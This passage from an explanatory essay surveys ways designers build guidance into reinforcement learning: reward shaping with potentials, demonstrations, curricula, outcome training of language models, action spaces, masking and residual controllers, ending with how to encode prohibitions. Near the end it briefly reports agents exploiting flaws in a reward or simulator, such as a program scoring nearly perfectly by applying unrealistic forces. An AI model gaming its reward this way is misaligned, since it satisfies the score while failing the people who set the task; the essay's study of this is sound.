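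A short calculation shows the failure at −1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent tries a slightly bad move that earns −0.01. The learning rule moves the estimate for that move from −1 toward −0.01 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.96. The bad move now has a higher estimate than the moves the agent has not tried, so the agent repeats it. Starting at +1 causes the opposite problem. Even the best move's estimate falls after the agent tries it, so the agent keeps trying all the others.

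To make up for the mismatch between the rewards and the starting Q-values, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This doesn't change how the states that receive the constant rank against each other. In another test on the grid, with rewards only at the goal, agents didn't learn the best route within 250,000 steps unless the constant had the right value.

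The remedy worked less reliably when every step earned −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, the constant is −20, so ending an episode anywhere brings an extra reward of about 20. Some agents learned very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Going to the goal was still the best policy, but those agents did not learn it in time.

The study also tested neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, and every step earns −1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential, which is imperfect advice because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. They compared agents with various constants and agents with no potential, training ten of each. Agents solved the task reliably in only two settings, both with a potential, and the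 better setting used the constant their theory recommends for the −1 rewards. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a potential based on the pole's angle also sped up learning, but a constant with the wrong sign made the agent fail almost completely.

The benefit may not carry over from these small tasks to larger ones, since *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found a marginal speed-up for a humanoid robot.

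Even a sensible potential can discourage small improvements. With γ = 0.95, moving from a state with a potential of 0.90 to one with a potential of 0.92 adds 0.95 × 0.92 − 0.90 = −0.026 to the reward, which penalizes progress. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement counts for more.

### Poor, changing and action-based potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested deliberately bad potentials in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, each square received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to increase with distance from the goal. Both kinds slowed learning, but the agents still learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes.

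The potentials in this experiment never converged, which earlier researchers had thought would prevent the agent from converging too. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the theorem still holds if the agent loses exactly as much on leaving a state as it received on entering it. If it receives 0.5 on entering but loses only 0.2 on leaving because the potential has since dropped, it keeps the difference, and circling may become worthwhile again.

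Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because no set of starting values can account for later changes. A designer who learns something new during training can add it to the potential without erasing what the agent has learned. In this case, the reward can hold guidance that the starting value function cannot.

Potentials can also affect the result when several agents learn together. In another of Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, two agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate for 10, with a loss of 10 if they chose different actions. Without potentials, they learned to coordinate less than 10 per cent of the time. Random, changing potentials made them coordinate more often by changing what they explored. The potentials did not create new stable outcomes, so the agents never settled on choosing different actions.

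Designers often have advice about actions, such as "brake here", which a potential for states can express only indirectly. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials of the form Φ(s, a). The formulas in *Different Approaches for Reward Shaping* show that the agent must then add the potential back to its Q-values when it chooses an action. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the designer gives the first a potential of 0.3 and the second none. The agent learns values of 0.6 and 0.8, so it will pick the worse action unless it adds back the 0.3.

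Designers do not always have to invent the potential themselves. Müller and Kudenko list methods that derive it from demonstrations or from instructions written in formal logic. Some schemes for scoring the reasoning steps of language models also use differences in potential. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues use extra rewards to transfer what an agent learned in one task to another. Their method needs only the old agent's policy, so it can be used even when that agent's value function is unavailable or the agent learned in a completely different way.

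## Putting guidance in demonstrations, starting policies and curricula

To use a value function or a potential, the designer has to assign a number to how promising each state is. Someone who can ride a bicycle may not know what number to give a lean of five degrees, but can still show how to ride. The designer can record what an expert did and train the agent's first policy on the recording, before using any reward. The designer can also change where the agent starts or how hard its first tasks are.

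### From a demonstration to a starting policy

The simplest way to use a recording of an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy by supervised learning to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. Reinforcement learning then continues from that policy with a reward for the result alone, as in AlphaGo.

A cloned policy is seldom good enough alone. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, explains that a slight departure from the recorded path takes the agent into situations the recording never covered. If a policy copies the expert correctly 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a departure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Training the cloned policy further helps because the agent meets the states its own mistakes lead to and can learn to recover from them.

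If the designer instead rewarded the agent for acting like the expert, imitation would become part of the goal. Suppose the expert doesn't know about the four-step shortcut from the earlier example, worth 0.857, and demonstrates the six-step route, worth 0.774. A reward of 0.02 for every move that matches the expert's adds 0.106 to the longer route, raising its value to 0.880 and making it the best policy. If the demonstration supplies only the starting policy, the shortcut is still worth more, and the agent can switch to it after finding it.

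Finding the shortcut may take a long time, though. The demonstration does not change the goal, but it does narrow the search. Suppose the shortcut takes four steps, each with two options, and leaves the known route at the first step. An untrained agent choosing at random finds it once in 16 attempts on average. A cloned policy that leaves the expert's route 1 per cent of the time, and then guesses the other three choices, finds it once in 800.

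### Keeping the demonstrations in the training data

An agent can also lose a good starting policy as soon as it begins to learn from the reward. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to a medium standard and then continued training with an *actor-critic* method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They kept the trained actor but gave the critic random weights. The critic's early estimates were meaningless, and the actor got worse by learning from them.

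*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by training a value function on the demonstrations and never deleting them. A person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The network trained on these recordings alone for 750,000 updates, then played the game and learned from both the recordings and its own experience. When its memory filled up, new experience replaced only its own older experience.

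Q-learning alone gets little from such recordings. They contain nothing about the actions the player did not take, so the network's values for those actions are arbitrary. The learning rule uses the highest value in the next state, which spreads the arbitrary numbers to other states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

J = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the player's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the network assigns a value of 0.5 to the player's action and 0.6 to another action, the penalty is (0.6 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.9. The penalty is zero only when the value of the player's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

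The penalty applied throughout training, but only in the recorded states. Besides giving the network a starting guess, it kept pushing the network towards the player's choice even when the agent's experience suggested a different action was better. The penalty did not change the return, so it gave the agent no incentive to steer back to states the player had visited, whereas a reward for matching the player would have given it one.

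During the first million steps, the agent did better than a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also beat the player's best score in 14 games. An agent trained only to copy the player did worse than the player in every game, so the first agent must have learned things from the game score that the recordings did not contain.

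In two games, Hester and colleagues also tested a learner that started with a memory full of demonstrations but could overwrite them. It did worse than the agent that kept them, but it also lacked the penalty and the early training, so the comparison does not isolate the value of keeping the demonstrations. The hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, provide better evidence, because there the agent used the demonstrations more often as training went on and it reached new screens where it needed them.

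### Skinner's shaping

Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends a different remedy for sparse rewards, which it takes from Skinner. Skinner and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began by rewarding anything that slightly resembled one, perhaps only looking at the ball, and then rewarded only behaviour that came closer and closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was sending the ball off the walls of the box.

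In the textbook's version of shaping for machines, the designer starts with a reward that the agent can already earn with its present behaviour, and gradually changes it into the reward for the real task. The designer may also make the task easier at first. Sutton and Barto point out that reward is sparse partly because the agent's policy seldom takes it to states that bring reward. Each stage of shaping improves the policy enough for the agent to reach the next reward.

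This kind of shaping satisfies the maxim only at the end. Looking at the ball is a means, and while the trainer rewards it, the best policy is to stare at the ball. The danger is smaller than with a permanent bonus because the trainer withdraws the reward once it is no longer needed. But the trainer has to watch closely and know which behaviour comes before a swipe.

### Starting next to the goal

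A designer can get much the same sequence of easy successes without changing the reward, by changing where each attempt starts. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early version called "learning from easy missions". The agent started close to the goal and then farther and farther away, with distance judged by how large the goal looked in its camera image.

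In the task with 20 choices in a row, a random agent that starts at the beginning needs about 2.1 million choices on average before its first reward. If every attempt instead starts just before the last choice, half of all guesses succeed, so the agent makes one wrong guess on average before the right one. Once it has learned that choice, the designer moves the start back by one. The agent again has a single unknown choice to guess, and then repeats what it already knows.

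When j choices remain, the agent needs on average one choice for the failed guess and j for the successful run. For a task with n choices, the total is:

(1 + 1) + (1 + 2) + … + (1 + n) = n(n + 3)/2

For n = 20 this comes to 230 choices, about 9,000 times fewer than before. The improbable events no longer have to happen together, so their probabilities do not multiply, and the total is the sum of the short searches. The calculation assumes that one success is enough to learn a choice. This is optimistic for a neural network, but slower learning would lengthen each search without making the total exponential again.

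Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the method for simulated robots. One of their examples is a robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. They kept a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and asked the designer for only one thing, an example of the finished state. Training then repeats these steps:

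1. The program takes short random walks from its current starting states, which begin with the finished state, to find new ones nearby.
2. The agent practises from these states, together with some earlier ones so that it does not forget them.
3. The program keeps the states from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always, and uses them for the next random walks.

The method requires a simulator, or some other way to put the robot into any chosen state. The task must also be reversible, so that random actions can lead from the goal back towards the usual start. Putting a ring on a peg qualifies because the robot can pull the ring off again, but cooking an omelette does not. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the starting states may be a biased sample, which can make the policy overfit to them or slow the expansion to new ones.

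### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

A demonstration already contains a path to the goal, so the designer does not need a reversible task. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses such a path to train an agent on an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

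The demonstration was a single game of about 15 minutes, recorded with a tool that let the player rewind after mistakes, and it scored 71,500 points. The agent began its attempts near the end of that recording. Whenever at least 20 per cent of attempts scored as well from the starting point as the demonstration had, the program moved that point earlier in the recording. The agent's only reward was the game's own points, with nothing added for copying the recorded moves.

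The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and took advantage of a key that reappears after enough time, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. A reward for imitating the demonstration would have discouraged both. For comparison, Hester and colleagues' agent scored about 4,740 on the same game, though it learned from different recordings.

Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to see how reliable the method was. The trained agent was also fragile. Its average score dropped to 10,000 when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where they found no settings that let the agent complete the whole curriculum.

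They also found it vital to move the starting point back gradually. Other methods start the agent at random points in a demonstration, which is appealing for tasks such as the backflip described in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023). An agent that always starts from standing must master the take-off before it can practise the landing, but random starting points let it practise both from the start of training.

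### Using a guide instead of a reset

A game can be restarted from a saved point partway through a task, but a real robot can't. Uchendu and colleagues get a similar effect with a *guide policy*, which may come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written program. The guide policy acts for the first h steps of each attempt, and the learning policy does the rest. At first, h covers nearly the whole task. It is reduced each time the two policies together perform well enough, until the learning policy acts alone.

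The guide can help even if it chooses the wrong actions, as long as it visits the states that the best policy would visit. Uchendu and colleagues prove that, with such a guide, the number of attempts a simple exploration method needs can grow polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for lifting an object or, in the harder version, one particular object. All the methods had the same demonstrations and could then practise for up to 100,000 steps. AW-Opt is an existing method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

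| Task and number of demonstrations | Copying | Q-learning with demonstrations in memory | AW-Opt | Q-learning with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, 20 | 19% | 0% | 33% | 91% |
| Any object, 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| One particular object, 20 | 5% | 29% | 44% | 54% |
| One particular object, 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% | 55% |

The guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 2,000 demonstrations, AW-Opt matched the guided method on the easier task, but on the harder one it succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the guided method. With 20,000, the two methods did about equally well on both tasks.

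Uchendu and colleagues also let the guide hand over at random moments instead of gradually earlier ones. Because final results in the grasping tasks were about the same, they suggest that reaching good states matters more than the order in which the agent reaches them. Their maze results are less clear. In a medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps, the gradual version scored 86.7 and the random one 56.2. Order may matter more in long tasks, which would also fit Salimans and Chen's findings in a 15-minute game.

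Uchendu and colleagues warn that the learner may inherit a bad guide's biases, and that a guide trained to stand still in a small maze could make learning slower than random exploration until the curriculum ends.

### Tasks graded by difficulty

Curricula can also vary the difficulty of the whole task. Schraner reports an earlier project that trained agents to play simulated eleven-a-side football against a hard computer opponent, with several ways of working up to it:

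| Curriculum | Average return against the hard opponent |
|---|---|
| None | −1.4 |
| Full matches at easy, medium and hard levels | −2.08 |
| Short practice scenarios as well as full matches | −0.85 |
| Difficulty raised by 0.05 after a fixed amount of training | −0.48 |
| Difficulty raised by 0.001 whenever the average return exceeded 0.9 | 1 |

The hard opponent is 0.95 on the difficulty scale. The figures come from the best version of each curriculum, which makes the curricula look slightly better. Even so, the obvious plan, easy then medium then hard, did worse than no curriculum. Schraner thinks this is because even its early matches were too hard. The best curriculum used hundreds of tiny steps and moved to the next only after the agent succeeded, much as Salimans and Chen's program did.

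A poorly graded curriculum wastes training time but does not change the goal. Every agent in the table still had to play the same hard opponent, so its return showed whether the curriculum had worked. A poorly chosen bonus counts toward the agent's return, so the return can be high even when the agent fails at the task.

### Pretraining as a starting policy

The largest starting policies in use are language models. A language model repeatedly chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This is behavioural cloning with the writers as experts, although most of them didn't write the text as a demonstration. Developers can then reward the resulting *base model* for correct answers to mathematics or programming problems,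 as they did with DeepSeek-R1.

Without pretraining, such a reward would be too sparse to learn from. If a model picked at random from 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular answer of 100 tokens would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. Many answers may be correct, but far too few to make up for such low odds. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, but a model that writes random tokens would almost never solve an equation.

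The reward therefore specifies only a correct answer, as the maxim recommends, and pretraining supplies most of the knowledge of how to find one. The model also inherits mistakes and habits from its pretraining text. Training on results can correct habits that lead to wrong answers, but it has no effect on habits that don't affect the score.

### Whether outcome training goes beyond the base model

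Researchers disagree about how much the later training can improve a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models beat their base models at k = 1, but the base models did better at large k. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and the study concludes that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

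A two-problem example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it has lost a solution that the base model would almost certainly find in 256 attempts.

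Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this training struggles with the hardest problems. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99 per cent of groups contain no correct answer.

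Cai and colleagues summarize several replies to the pessimistic view. Some researchers object to pass@k as a measure, and find that the training does improve reasoning when the score counts the steps as well as the final answer. Pass@k can reward luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Other researchers report that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve.

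Cai and colleagues' own response was a curriculum. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find which problems a model solved easily, rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the smaller model could solve, and they trained the smaller model on these solutions with supervised learning. Reinforcement learning then continued on problems suited to the model's current level, with a reward for correct answers. They repeated the cycle three times with each of five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

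On three sets of mathematics problems, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training on results lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 also improved in all five models.

The experiment supports Yue and colleagues more than its title suggests. They had already found that learning from a teacher model can give a model new ways of reasoning, and Cai and colleagues' method includes a teacher. The experiment shows that a few dozen demonstrations can give outcome training some successes to reinforce, as the 20 grasping demonstrations did for the robot arm, but it doesn't show that the reward alone would have been enough.

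Neither study establishes a firm limit, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it fails 256 times. If its true success rate is one in 1,000, all 256 attempts will fail 77 per cent of the time. Some of the improvement at k = 256 may therefore come from solutions that the base model could already produce, but very rarely. To find out, researchers could sample the base model many thousands of times on each problem that only the trained model solved, checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

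Large-scale training on a teacher's solutions can make a model forget what it already knew, which is partly why Cai and colleagues kept their set of demonstrations small. Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, which protects the earlier knowledge but also limits how much the model can change.

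## Putting guidance in the action space and controller

A starting policy affects which actions the agent tries first. The designer also decides what counts as an action. In a textbook exercise, Sutton and Barto ask how to define a driver's actions. They could be muscle twitches, positions of the steering wheel and pedals, turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one level or the designer is free to choose.

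The reward can be the same at every level, such as +1 for arriving, but how much the agent has to learn depends on the level. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes and passes ten junctions with two exits each. An agent that sets the pedals ten times per second makes 12,000 decisions before it can earn the reward, while one that only picks exits makes ten. Even if every wrong turn sends it back to the start, the second agent arrives after 2,046 random choices on average. But someone must already have built a system that drives between junctions, and the agent can never learn to brake better than that system does.

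The textbook's recycling robot, which collects drink cans in an office, shows how a designer can also leave out single actions. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. When the battery is high, it can only search or wait, because Sutton and Barto consider recharging foolish then. The omission does no harm in their model, because waiting keeps the battery as high as recharging would and may also bring in cans. But the model has only two charge levels. If "high" means anything above 40 per cent, a real robot passing its base at 45 per cent might do well to top up, but it couldn't learn to do so because recharging isn't an available action at that level.

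### Leaving the fine control to a controller

A robot's joints move because motors apply *torque*, or turning force. Instead of choosing torques, the policy can choose a target angle for each joint and let a simple controller work out the torque:

τ = kₚ(q* − q) − k_d q̇

q* is the target angle, q is the present angle, q̇ is the joint's speed, and kₚ and k_d are fixed numbers called gains. If kₚ is 100, the target is 0.5 radians and the joint is at rest at 0.3, the torque is 20. If something then pushes the joint back to 0.1 and holds it there, the torque rises to 40 before the policy has made another decision. The designer has built the knowledge of how to resist a disturbance into the controller, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

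Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, measured how much such choices matter. They trained simulated two-dimensional animals to imitate seven reference motions, using four kinds of action. A score of 1 is the highest possible reward. These are the scores for three of the motions:

| Action | Biped running | Raptor running (hand-made reference) | Dog bounding |
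|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Muscle activation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Target joint speed | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Target joint angle | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The choice of action space made little difference for the running biped, which had seven body parts, but a large one for the raptor and the dog, which had about 20 each. Agents that set joint angles learned fastest on six of the seven motions, according to the published scores. The comparison may favour them, though, because half the reward's weight was on matching the reference pose, which is itself a set of joint angles.

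Torque control has advantages in other tests. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which torque control beat joint-angle control on four-legged robots and another in which it transferred better from simulation to a two-legged robot. In both studies, the torque policies needed more training data.

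A designer can build in more of the solution with a *movement primitive*, a template for a motion such as a reach or a throw. The agent sets only the end point, the duration and a few numbers that shape the path. For walking, a *rhythm generator* swings each leg to and fro:

qᵢ(t) = A sin(2πft + φᵢ)

The agent chooses the swing size A, the frequency f, and a phase φᵢ for each leg, which sets when leg i moves relative to the others. For a four-legged robot, that is six numbers, compared with 6,000 for setting 12 joint angles 50 times per second for ten seconds. If the designer also fixes the phases so that diagonally opposite legs move together, the robot can learn a better trot but can't learn to gallop.

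Built-in knowledge can also be wrong about the real machine. Azimi and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up a block and to push one, then tested it on the real arm. In simulation, policies with all four kinds of action picked up the block in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. On the real arm they differed widely:

| What the policy sets | Picking success, 12 trials | Jerk while picking (m/s³) | Distance pushed (m) |
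|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speeds | 100% | 16 | 0.405 |
| Steps in joint angle | 100% | 53 | 0.104 |
| Steps in the hand's position | 42% | 27 | 0.050 |
| Speed of the hand | 0% | 25 | 0.000 |

Specifying actions as hand movements seems natural for picking something up, but it requires a further calculation to turn each hand command into joint commands. Azimi and colleagues think small errors in the simulated arm's dimensions made the results of this calculation inaccurate on the real arm, a problem that the return in simulation did not reveal.

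The jerk figures are relevant to the textbook's robot arm, which loses reward for jerky motion. The reward for picking up the block had no smoothness term, yet setting joint speeds produced less than a third as much jerk as setting steps in joint angle. Azimi and colleagues suggest that this is because a joint's position accumulates its speed over time, which evens out rapid changes in the commands. A designer may therefore get some smoothness from the action space, without having to decide how much it is worth relative to placing objects.

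These rankings may not hold for other robots. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) finds no consensus on best practice, and *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) shows that one label, such as "position action", can cover commands of very different scales. The reference point can matter too, as in *From Foundation to Application* (2026), where commanding changes in joint angle instead of absolute angles raised a robot's average success rate from 33.7 to 55.0 per cent.

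### Masking actions that do nothing

In complicated games, most of the actions in an agent's action space are impossible at any given moment. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents had 1,837,080 actions, including buying items they could not afford. The designer can penalize the agent for trying such actions or *mask* them so that the agent never picks them.

A policy network scores every action, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. Before this conversion, a mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number, which makes its probability effectively zero. If four actions have equal scores, each has a 25 per cent probability, and masking one raises the others to 33 per cent.

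Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game. The agent earned +1 when a worker harvested a resource and +1 when the worker brought it back. To give an order, the agent had to name the square of the unit it wanted to command. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares held such a unit. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, and averaged the results over four training runs:

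| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, agents with the penalty of 1 stopped choosing invalid units, but they harvested nothing. They had probably learned that doing nothing was the safest way to avoid losing reward. A mask can't have this effect because it doesn't change the reward.

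The last column shows that the agents had not fully learned the rule. Without the mask, agents on the largest map tried to command empty squares about 150 times per game. A designer who relies on a mask therefore has to keep it in place after training, whereas an agent that starts from a cloned policy has the knowledge in its own network.

Masking an impossible action removes no strategy, since the action would have done nothing. Omitting the recycling robot's recharge action does remove strategies, because recharging is possible and the designer has only judged it pointless. Designers also remove forbidden actions, which is a separate issue.

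### Skills that last several steps

An *option* is a ready-made skill that the agent can select as if it were one action. It consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a list of the states in which it can start. In the task that requires 20 correct choices in a row, suppose the agent can choose at each stage between one option that gets the next five choices right and another that gets them wrong. The agent then has to choose correctly only four times in a row, which takes 30 attempts on average instead of about 2.1 million.

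Mataric's ready-made behaviours, such as homing and avoiding, worked much like options. Her robots could learn when to go home but could not learn a better way of getting there.

Similarly, if the only action at the start of the earlier route is an option that follows all six steps, the agent can't take the four-step shortcut. The designer can prevent this by offering single steps as well, but the agent then has more actions to try and loses some of the speed that the option was meant to provide.

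### Adding a learned correction to a controller

Sometimes an engineer already has a controller that does most of the job. In *residual learning*, the agent learns a correction to it:

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

Here π(s) is the controller's action in state s, f_θ(s) is the learned correction, and the robot carries out their sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses a simple controller to push a connector into a socket. The controller moves the gripper towards the goal in proportion to the remaining distance, with a gain of 1 sideways and 0.3 downwards. If the gripper is 2 cm to the left of the socket and 5 cm above it, the command is 2 to the right and 1.5 down. If the connector tends to catch on the right-hand edge, the agent might learn a correction of −0.2 sideways, which reduces the sideways command to 1.8.

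*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the last layer of the correction network to zero before training. The correction is then zero in every state, so the robot starts by acting as the controller would, apart from any random exploration. For the agent, the controller is part of the environment. The agent's action a is added to the controller's action π(s), so a now has the effect that π(s) + a had before. The reward for moving an object to its target stays the same.

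A policy that starts at the controller's level can get worse if the value network is untrained, as happened for Uchendu and colleagues. Silver and colleagues trained the value network alone before changing the policy, but performance still dipped early in training before recovering.

In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to drag a block to a target with a hook, using noisy readings of both objects' positions. It earned reward only when the block was at the target. The controller succeeded about 15 per cent of the time, and an agent that learned from scratch almost never did. Adding a learned correction to the controller raised success to about 80 per cent. Another agent, which used the controller only to explore, began to succeed only after 5 million steps, so better exploration does not explain the whole gain.

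Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, tested the method on a real arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-built controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both with and without a learned correction. When each standing block was randomly straight or turned by 20 degrees either way, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction. The correction took about three hours to learn and consisted of small nudges that straightened the blocks.

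Johannink and colleagues did not put this knowledge in the reward. They argue that rewards for each stage of a task can amount to a description of the policy, and that getting a good policy from such rewards can be as hard as writing the policy directly. Their method lets the engineer specify either the reward or the policy, whichever is easier.

More recent work often replaces the hand-built controller with a policy trained on demonstrations. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Success at picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a box rose from 14 to 64 per cent after 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot data. Success at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23 to 64 per cent after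 343 attempts. The evaluators did not know which policy they were watching.

*CANDO* (2026) reports a similar gain on a two-armed robot, from 40 to 87.5 per cent on average over four tasks, though the objects were always in the same places.

It is unclear how good the base policy has to be. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) found little improvement when the base policy succeeded in fewer than about 20 per cent of trials, and consistent improvement above about 50 per cent. The woolly-ball policy started at 14 per cent and still improved greatly, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the method.

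### What the agent can no longer learn

None of these techniques changes what earns reward, so none can make the agent prefer a subgoal to the goal. They can only lower the best result the agent can reach. If a designer masks the first step of the four-step shortcut, believing it leads nowhere, the agent's return can never exceed 0.774, although the shortcut would give 0.857. The cloned policy in the earlier example could still find the shortcut, though rarely, but the masked agent never can, and its results don't show that a better route exists. If AlphaGo's designers had masked shoulder hits on the fifth line, it could not have played move 37.

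In residual learning, the designer chooses how many policies to exclude by limiting the size of the correction. If the correction can be any size, the agent can cancel the controller's action and substitute its own, so every policy remains possible. With a limit of five degrees per joint, the agent can't learn a grasp that differs from the controller's by 20. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes the same trade-off in earlier work, where a tightly restricted correction preserved the controller's safety guarantees but greatly limited how good the result could be.

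Excluding actions can help even when they would earn more reward, if they would earn it by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the simulator. The aircraft-stopping program that earned a nearly perfect score by applying enormous forces could not have done so if its actions had been limited to forces that real equipment can produce. Peng and van de Panne may have seen a similar problem with their simulated dog. When it controlled torques directly, it moved with an unnatural jitter but coped surprisingly well on bumpy ground. They suspect that the jitter kept its trunk from touching the ground long enough to count as a fall.

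Limits also protect a robot while it learns. Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without the base policy became faster but too aggressive for use on a real robot. A robot that can practise for only an hour loses little if the limits rule out strategies it would have needed a year to find.

A designer who is unsure about a limit can loosen it once the agent performs well, for example by allowing larger corrections or adding single-step actions to a set of options, and then continue training with the same reward. If the results improve, the limit was excluding something useful. Ankile and colleagues propose giving the agent more freedom in another way, by training the base policy to copy the corrected behaviour and then learning a new correction on top of it.

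## Whether forbidden means belong in the reward

Designers want to keep some limits even when loosening them would improve the results. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and taking the fastest path would knock over a vase. A rule against breaking the vase concerns how the robot moves the boxes, so Sutton and Barto's maxim seems to exclude it from the reward. But the designer would keep the rule even if it slowed every delivery, so by the test of ends and means, an intact vase is part of what the designer wants.

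Some prohibitions fail the test because they are only means to another goal. An order to stay a metre away from the vase is meant to protect it, and the designer would drop the order for a robot that could safely pass at ten centimetres. Whether a ban on lying passes depends on the reason for it. A shopkeeper who forbids a sales program to lie only because lies lead to refunds would drop the ban if the refunds stopped, but someone who thinks customers are entitled to the truth would keep it.

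People disagree about where to put a ban that is part of what the designer wants. It could go in the reward as a penalty, since according to the reward hypothesis, a reward can express any goal. It could be a separate constraint, which no amount of reward can outweigh. Or the designer could remove the forbidden action from the agent's options.

### A price or a limit

Suppose the shortcut earns a reward of 10 and breaks one vase, while the permitted route earns 7 and breaks none. With a penalty of 5 per vase, the shortcut is worth only 5, so the agent takes the permitted route. But a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. If the shortcut earns more than 12, it is worth more than 7 even after the penalty, and the agent breaks a vase on every trip.

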